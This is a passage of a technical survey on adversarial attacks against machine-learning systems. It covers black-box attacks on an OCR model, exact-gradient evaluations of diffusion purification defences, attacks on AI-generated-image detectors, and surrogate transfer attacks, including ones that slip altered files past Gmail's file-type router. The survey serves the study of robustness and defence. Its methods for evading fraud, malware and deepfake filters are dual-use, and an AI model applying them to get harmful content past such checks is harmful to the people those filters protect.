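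### A document reader that returns only text

Some systems return text instead of a score or label. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes images of pages. A company might put such a model in front of a filter for fraudulent invoices. The pipeline rounds pixel values, compresses the page as a JPEG, cuts it into tiles and generates text one token at a time, so the full pipeline has no ordinary gradient. Although the model's weights are public, the attack used only the text it returned.

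They regard this as even less feedback than a decision-based attacker gets, because text has no fixed set of labels and no obvious decision boundary. But a long text also contains more information than one label, and they used it to build a score of their own:

$$\rho(a,b) = \frac{2M}{|a| + |b|}$$

Here $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of two texts and $M$ is the number of characters in their matching blocks. "AMOUNT 100" and "AMOUNT 700" have ten characters each, counting the space, and nine of them match, so $\rho$ is 0.9. The attacker tries to lower the similarity to the original text or raise the similarity to a chosen replacement.

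From there the attack resembles NES. At each step, the attacker tests four random directions, forwards and backwards, and then checks the updated page, which takes nine queries. With one query for the original page, 20 steps take at most $1 + 9 \times 20 = 181$ queries. The test changes must be fairly large because rounding and compression can erase small ones.

Sun and colleagues tested nine English pages at a budget of 8/255 and counted an attack as successful if $\rho$ fell to 0.05 or less. None succeeded. On a separate demonstration page, the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated itself, and $\rho$ fell to 0.057. Attempts to make the reader produce a chosen text also failed. On the Chinese pages set aside for these attempts, the output didn't change, and on one demonstration page it shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters without including the requested phrase.

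These failures are weak evidence that the reader is secure. The threshold was strict, since a page with half its text wrong would still count as a failed attack. The search was also very short. Sun and colleagues stress that the number of queries per step doesn't depend on image size, but with a fixed number of queries, the gradient estimate gets worse as the image grows. By the error formula given earlier for NES, sampling four directions on a colour page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would give an error almost 900 times as long as the gradient, even if the score changed smoothly.

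The damage on the demonstration pages is also hard to interpret, because Sun and colleagues had not yet compared the attack with plain noise, blur or compression, or checked whether the reader outputs the same text when run twice on the same page.

An attacker can also reduce the text output to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a particular amount still appears, and then use a decision-based attack. *AIRRI* (2026) reports tests of ADBA, RayS and another black-box attack on selected lines of documents, using three text readers. At a perturbation budget of 64/255, ADBA raised the share of wrong characters in those lines to between 49% and 58% on one dataset. RayS reached 11% on one reader and 26% on another. That budget is eight times the one Sun and colleagues used, so the results don't show that an attacker could do the same with a barely visible change.

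Because DeepSeek-OCR's weights are public, an attacker could also compute gradients through the model and use BPDA for the rounding and compression. Sun and colleagues leave the comparison with a white-box attack to future work. Without that comparison, nobody knows how much of the model's resistance comes from returning only text and how much from the small number of queries.

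## Diffusion-based defences and detectors: a gradient once thought out of reach

Pipelines containing a diffusion model have a useful gradient, but for several years it seemed to require too much computation to obtain. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps, each of which runs a large neural network. The steps are differentiable, but an attacker who wants the gradient of the whole pipeline has to work back through all of them.

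### Purifying an image before classifying it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, a defence that cleans every image before an ordinary classifier sees it. DiffPure first mixes the image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

An $\alpha$ close to 1 adds a little noise and an $\alpha$ close to 0 adds a lot. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result.

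The noise is meant to overwhelm the attacker's perturbation, and the diffusion model, trained on clean images, is meant to replace the perturbation with ordinary detail. The noise must be strong enough for this without also erasing the object in the picture. For CIFAR-10 images and attacks that may change each pixel by at most 8/255, Nie and colleagues add noise for a tenth of the model's full schedule. With common settings, this noise is typically about five times as large as that limit.

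An operator can put such a purifier in front of an existing classifier without retraining the classifier, but purification is too slow for real-time use. In the original tests, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64%, about five percentage points above the best comparable classifier trained on adversarial inputs.

### Why the gradient did not fit in memory

The derivative of each denoising step depends on the values the network computed during that step. Ordinary backpropagation starts from the last step, so it has to store every earlier step's values until it reaches them. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly doubles the memory needed.

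*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) measured this for batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images. On an RTX A6000 graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, an earlier attack using ordinary backpropagation could not reach 30 steps, while DiffPure's implementation takes 100.

Nie and colleagues pointed out that the designers of earlier purification defences had avoided this problem by testing only with black-box attacks or approximate gradients. A common choice was BPDA, which can skip the purification on the backward pass. It works poorly here because purification does much more than slightly alter the image. In tests by Kang and colleagues, DiffPure still had 78.13% accuracy under a BPDA attack.

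### Attempts to avoid storing every step

For their own tests, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation. Solving a second equation in the opposite direction gives the gradient. The solver recalculates the intermediate images on the way back instead of storing them, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

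The recalculated images are only approximate, though. Suppose each step shrinks a number by 10%, so that ten steps take it from 1 to 0.35. A simple solver running backwards has only the later value to work from, so it adds 10% of that value at each step. After ten steps it reaches 0.90 instead of 1. Smaller steps reduce the error, but if it is large, the attacker computes derivatives at images the pipeline never produced.

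Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that this was weakening the attacks. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they built a surrogate process short enough to fit in memory, and they backpropagated through it directly. They then tested the resulting adversarial images on the real defence.

The surrogate process also gives an approximate gradient, but one that makes the attack much stronger. Lee and Kim ran PGD against DiffPure, averaging over random runs with EOT. Robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. For another diffusion defence, GDMP, it fell from 75.59% with BPDA to 24.06% with surrogate gradients.

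They found a similar problem in SODEF, a defence that does not use diffusion. The classifier's robust accuracy was 53.69% without SODEF. With SODEF, it was 57.76% under an adjoint attack, so the defence seemed to help. Under an attack using direct backpropagation, it was 49.28%, below the undefended classifier's accuracy.

Kang and colleagues returned to the full-length process and divided it into segments. Their method stores the images between steps and recomputes the network's internal values one segment at a time, which let them handle 1,000 steps with almost constant memory. Because they worried that the gradient would vanish or explode over such a long computation, they added a second loss to give the attack a signal closer to the input. This loss rewards the attack for pushing the partly denoised images away from the corresponding noisy ones. They reported a robust accuracy of 46.88%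 for DiffPure, similar to Lee and Kim's result.

### Gradient checkpointing

The segment method closely resembles gradient checkpointing, which Tianqi Chen and colleagues had described in 2016 as a way to train deep networks with less memory. Applied to a purifier, it works as follows:

1. Run the whole purification forwards, keeping only the image before each step and the random noise used in that step.
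2. Classify the purified image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to it.
3. Take the stored image from before the last step and run that one step again with the same noise, this time keeping the network's internal numbers.
4. Backpropagate through the step to turn the gradient at its output into the gradient at its input, then discard the internal numbers.
5. Do the same for the step before, and continue back to the original image.

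If one denoising step is $x_{t-1} = D(x_t, z_t)$, with $z_t$ as its random noise, step 4 is an application of the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \left(\frac{\partial D(x_t, z_t)}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}$$

Squaring a number three times shows why this gives the exact gradient. Starting from 1.1, the results are 1.21, 1.4641 and 2.1436. The derivative of squaring is twice the input, so the attacker works backwards from the stored values and multiplies $2 \times 1.4641$ by $2 \times 1.21$ and then by $2 \times 1.1$, which gives 15.59. Squaring $x$ three times gives $x^8$, whose derivative at 1.1 is also 15.59.

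The stored images take up little space. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 100 images and their noise fill about 2.5 megabytes at four bytes per value. The network's internal values fill the graphics card's memory, and checkpointing keeps them for only one step at a time, so the attacker has to run every step twice.

*ADBM* (2024), which proposes an improved purifier, also re-tests DiffPure with the full gradient. The attack takes 200 PGD steps and averages over 20 random runs at each step. Attacking the original 100-step DiffPure this way would take 400,000 runs of the diffusion network for a single image, so the main test used a version with five denoising steps, which had a robust accuracy of 42.2%.

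The number of denoising steps made almost no difference to DiffPure's robust accuracy, which was 42.7% with two steps and 43.0% with one. The long chain of steps therefore did not make DiffPure more robust, although it did make the defence harder to test.

### The 2026 re-test

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, applied checkpointing to DiffPure with all 100 denoising steps. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 42.75%, compared with 70.64% in the original adjoint test.

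The two tests differed in more than the gradient. Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 512 random images, while Du and colleagues used 510 images and ran only one of AutoAttack's components, an improved version of PGD, for 100 steps. Both averaged gradients over 20 random runs. Du and colleagues also purified each adversarial image 50 times and averaged the classifier's outputs to find the label the defence gives on average. With only one purification per image, the figure was 45.69%, so the repeated purification accounts for only three points of the difference.

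Averaging over several purifications matters more for the reliability of the result. Du and colleagues repeated an attack three times on the same 60 images. With one purification per image, robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50, it ranged only from 55.00% to 58.33%.

Averaging also makes the final label more consistent. If purification leads to the wrong label in 60% of single runs, a majority vote over 50 runs is wrong about 90% of the time. In the same way, voting makes errors rarer on images that are usually classified correctly. DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered images therefore rose from 89.00% to 93.33% with averaging, even as its robust accuracy fell.

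Du and colleagues warn that counting an attack as successful as soon as the defence fails on one random run exaggerates the attack's strength. When they re-tested images from DiffAttack with their own procedure, DiffPure's accuracy was 55.49% with one purification and 61.57% with 50, compared with the 46.88% that Kang and colleagues had reported. They also found that DiffAttack's code for this defence still relied on the adjoint method.

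Across the studies, DiffPure's measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the combination of gradient and attack. The table gives this accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | Adjoint gradient | Surrogate gradient | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.64% (Nie and colleagues) | 63.60% (Lee and Kim) | 62.70% (*ADBM*) |
| PGD with EOT | 74.38% (Lee and Kim) | 46.84% (Lee and Kim) | 42.2% (*ADBM*); 43.53% with one purification (Du and colleagues) |

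The images and settings vary, so differences of a few points mean little. But replacing AutoAttack with PGD did not help while the gradient was poor, and an exact gradient lowered AutoAttack's figure by only about eight points. The large drop came from changing both the attack and the gradient. AutoAttack may do worse partly because it can stop working on an image after succeeding once by chance. Kang and colleagues deliberately kept optimising such images.

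Results for the adjoint attack vary between studies. When Du and colleagues ran it themselves with PGD, DiffPure kept 88.33% accuracy with one purification, barely below its accuracy on unaltered images. (They report a sample of 100 images, but the percentages fit 60.) The size of the improvement from exact gradients therefore depends on whose adjoint attack is the baseline. The exact-gradient results are more consistent. Robust accuracy under PGD was 42% to 44% in two separate studies.

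Exact gradients are not always enough for an attack to succeed. Du and colleagues also attacked a defence that purifies images with an energy-based model, which repeatedly adjusts an image using the model's own gradient. Computing the exact gradient for the attack therefore requires second derivatives, but the second derivative of the original network's activation function is zero almost everywhere. With 50 replicates, the original model kept 53.5% accuracy under attack. When Du and colleagues trained a version with a smooth activation function, the exact-gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 6.08%, while BPDA left it at 49.80%. An attacker could try using the smooth version's gradient against the original.

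### What the missing gradient had hidden

DiffPure's gradient was out of reach for ordinary backpropagation, but it could be computed with checkpointing, a technique that was already six years old when DiffPure appeared. On the same hardware, Du and colleagues needed 18 minutes per image with checkpointing and 23 with the adjoint method, which DiffPure's designers had chosen. Lee and Kim's surrogate attack took about four minutes, but left accuracy at 50.59%.

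Testing is still slow. Each experiment on DiffPure took Du and colleagues nine days, although their graphics cards had only 12 gigabytes of memory each. An attack that runs out of memory fails, but someone who needs only one adversarial image may be willing to wait, so eighteen minutes of computation is not much protection against them.

Attacks that need only forward passes would probably not have revealed the weakness. Kang and colleagues tried two on DiffPure, whose accuracy on unaltered images was 89.02%. Accuracy fell to 82.81% under Square Attack and to 83.37% under SPSA, which estimates gradients from random changes to the input. Both attacks did worse than the flawed adjoint attack, so testers would not have seen the usual warning sign of gradient masking, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one.

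*ADBM* reports the same pattern for its own purifier on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The black-box attacks barely lowered its accuracy from 93.5%, but a white-box attack reduced it to 47.9%.

The purifier's randomness probably explains much of this. Averaging it out takes a lot of compute, because each query already requires many runs of the diffusion network. Against the 100-step version of DiffPure, 5,000 queries, each averaged over 20 purifications, would take ten million network runs. The gradient attack in *ADBM* takes 400,000, plus the backward passes and the repeated steps, and yields much more information.

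DiffPure may therefore be a fairly strong defence against an outsider who can only submit queries. Its operator has more reason to worry about the model's parameters leaking than the operator of an ordinary image classifier, which an outsider can often fool with a few hundred queries anyway.

### Detecting generated images by rebuilding them

Some of the detectors mentioned earlier also use generative models. They rebuild an image, with either a full diffusion model or an autoencoder alone, and treat it as AI-generated if the error is small.

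Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked three such detectors in a study from April 2026:

- DIRE runs the diffusion process from the image to noise and back again. A trained classifier then examines the difference between each original pixel and its rebuilt value.
- LaRE² first compresses the image into a smaller set of numbers. It adds noise once, asks the diffusion model to predict that noise, and gives the errors to a trained classifier.
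- AEROBLADE skips diffusion. It compresses and rebuilds the image with the generator's autoencoder, measures the difference with LPIPS, an estimate of how different two images look to people, and applies a threshold.

Only DIRE has the memory problem. Jiang and colleagues used the adjoint method to get a gradient through its long reconstruction. The attack worked very well, even though adjoint gradients had been so misleading for DiffPure. One likely reason is that DIRE's reconstruction adds no new random noise, so each run gives the same result.

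These detectors also rely on a very weak signal, which even a rough gradient can be enough to disrupt. On average, the attack changed DIRE's reconstruction errors by about 90% of their original size.

Jiang and colleagues tested the three methods with four image generators, using 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images for each. They altered both kinds, trying to make real images look generated and generated ones look real. DIRE had been almost perfect on unaltered images from the generator it was trained on. After 100 steps of an improved PGD attack at 8/255, every detector's accuracy was close to zero. At 1/255, AEROBLADE still classified about 20% of images correctly.

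Purification does not protect these detectors, because it removes the traces they need. Even on unattacked images, it reduced accuracy to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE, where guessing would give 50%.

Training on adversarial inputs worked better in one case. LaRE² reached 90.3% robust accuracy on images from the generator FLUX, but only 23.1% to 38.5% on images from the other three generators. DIRE's robust accuracy stayed at or near zero. Jiang and colleagues did not backpropagate through the diffusion model during this training, to save computation, so more thorough training might work better.

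### Attacking without a classifier

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, from August 2026, covers AEROBLADE and two related detectors, HFI and RDD. HFI compares an image's reconstruction error with that of a blurred copy, and RDD adds the same comparison with a rotated copy. Ordinary backpropagation works on the autoencoder, but the detectors have no classification loss to differentiate, which was the obstacle to a gradient attack.

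The study tries two objectives. One pushes the compressed version of the altered image as far as possible from the compressed original. The other increases the LPIPS distance between the altered image and its reconstruction:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x+\eta,\; \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x+\eta))\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the perturbation, $\epsilon$ is the budget, $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the image and $\mathcal{D}$ rebuilds it. The attack alters only generated images, as someone trying to pass off a fake as a photograph would.

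These detectors have no fixed threshold, so the study measures AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random real image and a random fake in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing. Before the attack, detection was highly reliable when the detector's autoencoder suited the generator. A budget of 3/255 or 4/255 was generally enough to lower AUROC to 0.5 or below for all three detectors within 20 PGD steps.

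The LPIPS attack was the more effective of the two, but its changes were more visible. Light JPEG compression slightly improved detection, but stronger compression did not, partly because it also made real images harder to classify correctly. The sample was small, with 300 generated images and 100 real ones.

Neither "white-box" nor "black-box" describes this attack well, because the attacker needs only an autoencoder and never looks at the detector. Someone who made a picture with an open model already has the autoencoder most likely to reveal that the picture was generated. The attack still worked on pictures from Midjourney, a commercial generator, even though the study used an autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 2, an open model.

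### Transfer to unknown detectors

In the August study, the same altered images worked against all three detectors, and attacks on one autoencoder also lowered the performance of detectors that used another. This is strong evidence that attacks transfer within one family of methods.

Jiang and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the attacker knew neither the target's detection method nor the generator behind its training data. Average accuracy fell to between 49% and 52% for every pair of methods, although the averages include some pairs whose training data came from the same generator. In some cases, random noise of the same maximum size was much less harmful, leaving DIRE with about 85% accuracy and LaRE² with about 75% on FLUX images.

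Jiang and colleagues found that the target detectors tended to give every altered image the same label, which is right for half of a balanced test set. An accuracy of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the fakes passed as real. All of them pass if the shared label is "real", and none do if it is "generated", in which case the attack has failed.

They also gave the detectors images of pure noise to see which label each would default to. AEROBLADE always labelled the noise "real", while DIRE trained on the generator ADM always labelled it "generated". If altered images get the same labels, the transferred attack would let fakes past AEROBLADE but not past that version of DIRE. It could still do harm by making that version label real photographs "generated". An operator would learn more from the share of altered fakes that pass than from the overall accuracy.

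Forward passes alone could have exposed some of this weakness earlier. Ordinary noise, blur and JPEG compression reduced the detectors' performance in the August study, though they usually damaged the image more for the same effect. Neither study reports a query-based search, so how many queries one would take is unknown. AEROBLADE looks like an easy target for such a search, because it always returns the same numerical score for a given image and needs only a single pass through a publicly downloadable autoencoder.

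## Whether a deployed model stays hidden

Outsiders can't compute the gradient of a secret model, but they can often compute the gradient of a similar one. For example, the August 2026 attack on reconstruction-based detectors needed only a public autoencoder. Outsiders may also be able to copy a secret model by querying it, or extract it from an app on their phone.

### Borrowing a gradient

A transfer attack on a hidden target has three steps:

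1. Collect surrogate models that do the same job as the target, by downloading public ones or training new ones on similar data.
2. Use their gradients to find one change to the input that fools all of them.
3. Submit the altered input to the target.

Papernot and colleagues queried a target model, trained a copy on its answers and then attacked the copy. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of model stealing, credits them with the first attack that used a stolen copy as the surrogate. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (Juuti, Atli and Asokan, 2019) credits Liu and colleagues with showing that attacks on several surrogates at once transfer better than attacks on one.

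With $N$ surrogates $f_1, \dots, f_N$, the attacker typically runs PGD on their average loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L\big(f_j(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The three-input detector shows why averaging helps. Its weights are $(2, -1, 0.5)$, and the attacker tries to get $(1, 0, 1)$ past it using a surrogate with weights $(1.5, -0.5, -0.2)$. The surrogate's third weight has the wrong sign, so a signed step of size 1 moves that input the wrong way and produces $(0, 1, 2)$. The surrogate passes this input with a logit of −0.9, but the real detector gives it a logit of 0 and a score of 0.5, which still counts as malicious.

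Suppose the attacker trains another surrogate, with weights $(1.8, -1.2, 0.6)$, and lowers the average of the two logits instead. The average weights are $(1.65, -0.85, 0.2)$, so all three now have the correct sign. The step leads to $(0, 1, 0)$, which evades the detector.

For linear models, it is easy to calculate how good a surrogate has to be. If the target has weights $w_i$ and the surrogate has weights $w'_i$, a signed step of size $\epsilon$ against the surrogate changes the target's logit by

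$$\Delta z = -\epsilon \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(w'_i)$$

If the target's weights are all the same size and the surrogate has the right sign for a share $q$ of them, the logit falls $2q - 1$ times as much as in a white-box attack. With 55% of the signs right, it falls a tenth as much. Estimating the signs that accurately from scores took about 4,800 queries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so even a poor surrogate can save an attacker many queries.

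*Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) summarises researchers' main explanations for why separately trained models make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues argued that models trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries, even if their architectures differ. Tramèr and colleagues added that the adversarial inputs around an image fill a space with many dimensions, and that spaces with more dimensions are more likely to overlap between models.

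*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) traces the shared errors to the data. Training images contain patterns that help a model classify new images but that a tiny perturbation can alter. Models trained on separate samples of the same data tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so altering a pattern to fool one model often fools the others.

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) may have found such a pattern in a detector of AI-generated images. The average of the perturbations that fooled it had a regular structure aligned with the 8-by-8 blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected, but had not confirmed, that the detector had learned a compression artefact in its training images. Another detector trained on those images could easily have learned it too.

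They also ran an early transfer attack on this detector, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to recognise images from a generator called ProGAN. Their surrogate was a smaller ResNet-18, trained from scratch on images from the same generator. The surrogate's AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was only 0.85, while the target's was 0.96.

With full access to the target, changing pixel values by at most 1/255 reduced its AUC to 0.0005. The same kind of attack on the surrogate reduced the target's AUC to 0.22, where guessing would give 0.5. The surrogate was a worse detector than the target, but attacks built on it still worked against the target, probably helped by the shared generator.

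### Gmail's file-type router

Attackers didn't need a surrogate model for Magika while Gmail was running the published parameters. With the Gmail team's permission, Nasr and colleagues sent several files through the service and confirmed that the router behaved like the public version.

When the altered files didn't have to work, changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika with 90% success on 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types. A second test used seven common formats, including PDFs and Office documents, and changed only bytes that could be altered without breaking the file. Reaching 90% success then took 13 bytes. With no limit on the number of bytes, every attack succeeded.

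The test of the whole filter used a single malicious PDF with no file extension, which might have stopped some recipients' devices from opening it. The experiment shows that a weakness in the router could let malware through Gmail, but it doesn't show how often a criminal would have succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues then looked for a way to keep Magika public while running a private version in Gmail. They assumed a grey-box attacker with training data similar to Google's.

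| Difference between the public and private models | Result of transfer attacks |
|---|---|
| New random seed for training | 35% success at 10 bytes from one surrogate; with many surrogates, success approached that of a direct attack |
| Different architecture | Lower success from one surrogate; a varied set of surrogates recovered some of the loss |
| Different parts of the file used as input | Much lower success from one surrogate; above 90% with a large set |
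| Private model also trained on altered files | Few successes up to the number of bytes used in training, but nearly 100% beyond it |
| Gradients deliberately made dissimilar | Lower success from the public model; additional surrogates recovered much of the loss |
| Input scrambled with a secret key | 20% success at 50 bytes, using 512 surrogates |

Retraining alone therefore protected only against attackers who would not train many models themselves. Training on altered files also lowered accuracy on ordinary files, from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% when they changed up to 15.

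The last defence in the table uses one round of AES, a standard encryption algorithm that normally runs at least ten. This round scrambles each 16-byte block of a file with a secret key before the private model receives it. A surrogate trained with a different key learns from different patterns, so its errors no longer match the private model's. More rounds would hide the file's patterns from the private model too, and its accuracy fell sharply when Nasr and colleagues added them. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

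This is closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than hiding the whole design, because the attacker may know everything about the method except the key and the trained parameters. But the key is harder to replace than an ordinary encryption key. The private model learned from files scrambled with that key, so replacing a leaked key would require training a new model.

The 20% success rate is for transfer attacks that change 50 bytes, but many files have room for over 1,000 harmless changes. Even random changes fooled the private model when there were enough of them. Nasr and colleagues warn that an attacker could still succeed through a long search using queries or with access to the private parameters. Google has since deployed the defence, and the original attacks no longer work against the production system.

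### Which surrogates work

The Magika surrogates closely resembled their target. Attackers of other detectors may know much less about the architecture or training data. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (September 2026) measured how much each kind of resemblance matters for transfer.

They trained 60 detectors of manipulated or generated faces, combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. Using every detector as a surrogate for every other gave 3,540 pairs. For each surrogate, they altered 2,000 fake images by up to 8/255, trying to make them pass as real. They used a version of AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, combined with EOT to average over small rotations, shifts, resizing and noise.

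The table shows how many percentage points a shared property added to the success rate when the other measured properties were held fixed.

| Property shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner with EOT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type of network (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

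Whether an attack transfers depends partly on the attack itself, so no single property of the models determines it. The effect of pretraining on transfer matters particularly to operators, since many of them start from a public model and train it further for their own task. If the finished detector keeps some of the public model's weaknesses, an attacker can download that public model and have a useful surrogate, even though the detector itself is secret.

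Across all pairs of surrogate and target models, the average success rate was only 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for Carlini–Wagner. Both attacks succeeded on their own surrogates more than 99% of the time, so the low averages come from poor transfer rather than weak attacks. The averages also include many surrogates that an informed attacker would never choose.

Different surrogates often work on different images, too. If 20 surrogates each succeeded independently on 7% of images, at least one would fool the target on 77% of them. Mamede and colleagues therefore also counted an attack as successful if any surrogate produced a version of the image that fooled the target, excluding surrogates that shared the target's exact design or had all of its fake training images. The average success rate by this measure was 64.48%.

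That figure is an upper bound for this set of surrogates because it assumes the attacker knows which version of each image will work. With two attacks per surrogate, the attacker has 60 versions to choose from against most targets, and 80 against those trained on every type of fake. The averages are a better guide if the attacker must pick one version without feedback, but success may come closer to 64% if the attacker can submit the versions one after another and the operator allows that many attempts.

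The detectors were also fairly weak to begin with. Their average AUROC was 0.75 on a mixture of fakes and 0.63 when the real images came from another collection. Mamede and colleagues counted only fakes that the target had originally caught, but some of those may have been close to its threshold. They also trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results depend on chance during training.

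### When the surrogates do not match

Tests on public detectors can make transfer look easier than it would be against a company's private model. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested transfer to both kinds of model in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*. They started with four public detector designs, all trained on images from the same generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4.

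With a single surrogate, attack success varied widely. The target UnivFD uses features from CLIP, a public model that links images with text. UnivFD's AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.180 when the surrogate also used CLIP, but only to 0.805 when it used a convolutional network. This fits the effect of shared pretraining in the 60-detector study.

For each target, Mavali and colleagues then attacked the other three detectors together, resizing the image randomly during the attack. The targets' average AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.02 or less at a budget of 8/255. No target was among its own surrogates, but the detectors shared training images, which made the attack easier.

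HIVE, a commercial detector, was a harder target because its design and training data were unknown. The attack, which used all four public detectors as surrogates, lowered HIVE's AUROC from 0.989 to 0.766 on 200 images, a much smaller effect than on the public detectors. HIVE's team confirmed the results.

AUROC also combines two kinds of error here, because Mavali and colleagues altered real photographs as well as fakes. On one set of high-resolution images, 28% of the fakes passed as real at a budget of 4/255 but only 18% at 8/255, so an attacker hiding a fake would have done better with the smaller change. The larger changes seem to have acted as noise that HIVE associates with generated images.

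Preprocessing can weaken a transferred perturbation further. Mavali and colleagues tested attacks after shrinking the images to 75% and compressing them as fairly low-quality JPEGs, a common level of processing on social media. For attacks from single surrogates, the average AUROC rose from 0.488 to 0.576. After much harsher processing, AUROC under the strongest attack was 0.282, but AUROC on unattacked images fell to 0.666. Compressing uploads to remove an attacker's changes may therefore also make fakes harder to recognise.

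Some published results are too optimistic simply because the researchers never saved their altered images in a normal file format. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of transfer attacks, notes this omission in several studies. Saving rounds the pixel values, which can remove very small changes. An early version of Carlini and Farid's white-box attack stopped working for this reason after they saved the images as PNG files.

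*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) raises another problem with the usual test, which attacks several targets from one ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate. Changing only the surrogate could produce high success rates, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that the attack method itself transfers well.

An attacker doesn't always need a surrogate that closely matches the target. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports that an attack using three public CLIP models as surrogates had an 81.4% success rate against frontier models that process both images and text. The rate fell to as low as 60.0% with fewer surrogates. These targets are general-purpose models, not specialised detectors, but an operator could use one as an image filter. At the strongest setting, the attack took about four minutes per image.

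A defender can't test every surrogate an attacker might use. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends testing more than two, including one that represents inputs much as the target does and one that represents them differently. That seems a sensible minimum, but the 60-detector study suggests a few surrogates can easily miss a weakness.

### Using surrogates to guide queries

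When a transferred input fails, the attacker can still use the surrogates to choose better queries. Juuti and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 against Google's Cloud Vision service. They started with a picture that already had the label they wanted and gradually made it more like the picture they wanted the service to mislabel. They used gradients from public image classifiers to keep that label, so they needed queries mainly to check the result.

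The attack took about 500 queries, compared with an estimated 20,000 or so for Ilyas and colleagues' earlier attack on the service. At the 2019 price, the cost fell from about $30 to 75 cents. The comparison is rough because each figure comes from a single example and Google had changed the model between the two attacks.

*TIGA* (Du, Bao and colleagues, July 2026; not the Du of the DiffPure re-test) combined surrogates and queries while an image was still being generated. A diffusion model produced faces in 50 denoising steps. At each step, the attack estimated how to change the unfinished image so that the target would score the result as more likely to be real.

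Surrogates provide a first guess at this direction, $\hat g$. The attack mixes it with a random direction $r_\perp$ at right angles to it:

$$\tilde u = \frac{\beta\,\hat g + (1-\beta)\,r_\perp}{\lVert \beta\,\hat g + (1-\beta)\,r_\perp \rVert}$$

The attack ignores the surrogates' direction when $\beta = 0$ and searches only along it when $\beta = 1$. Du and colleagues used 0.5. They queried the target after a small step forwards and backwards along each mixed direction, then gave more weight to directions that changed the score more, much as NES does with purely random directions.

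The unfinished image has 12,288 values, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to the target's gradient, with a typical cosine of 0.009. Suppose the direction estimated from the surrogates has a cosine of 0.1 with that gradient. An equal mixture of the estimated and random directions then has a cosine of about 0.07, so each pair of queries changes the score by nearly eight times as much as with a random direction alone. The random part lets the attack correct for differences between the surrogates and the target.

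The attack tries ten directions at each of 50 steps, which takes 1,000 queries per image. It always succeeded in tests on four detectors, each attacked with the other three as surrogates. The average success rate fell to 93.54% without the surrogates' guidance and to 82.84% without queries.

An attacker can also succeed without surrogates. With up to 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded 99.89% of the time on the same detectors, and an attack using realistic blur, compression and lighting changes succeeded 99.61% of the time. TIGA's advantage was mainly image quality, especially compared with Square Attack. It also doesn't have to preserve an existing picture, so it could change hair colour or skin tone as long as the face looked natural.

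Du and colleagues trained all four detectors on images from the same diffusion model, which probably made the surrogates unusually useful. They also tested the finished images on five other detectors not used in the attack. Three of these misclassified 4% to 22% of the generated faces as real before the attack and 22% to 86% after it, depending on the detector and the original target. The other two already missed most of the faces before the attack, so their results are of little use for judging how well it transfers.

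### Copying a model through its answers

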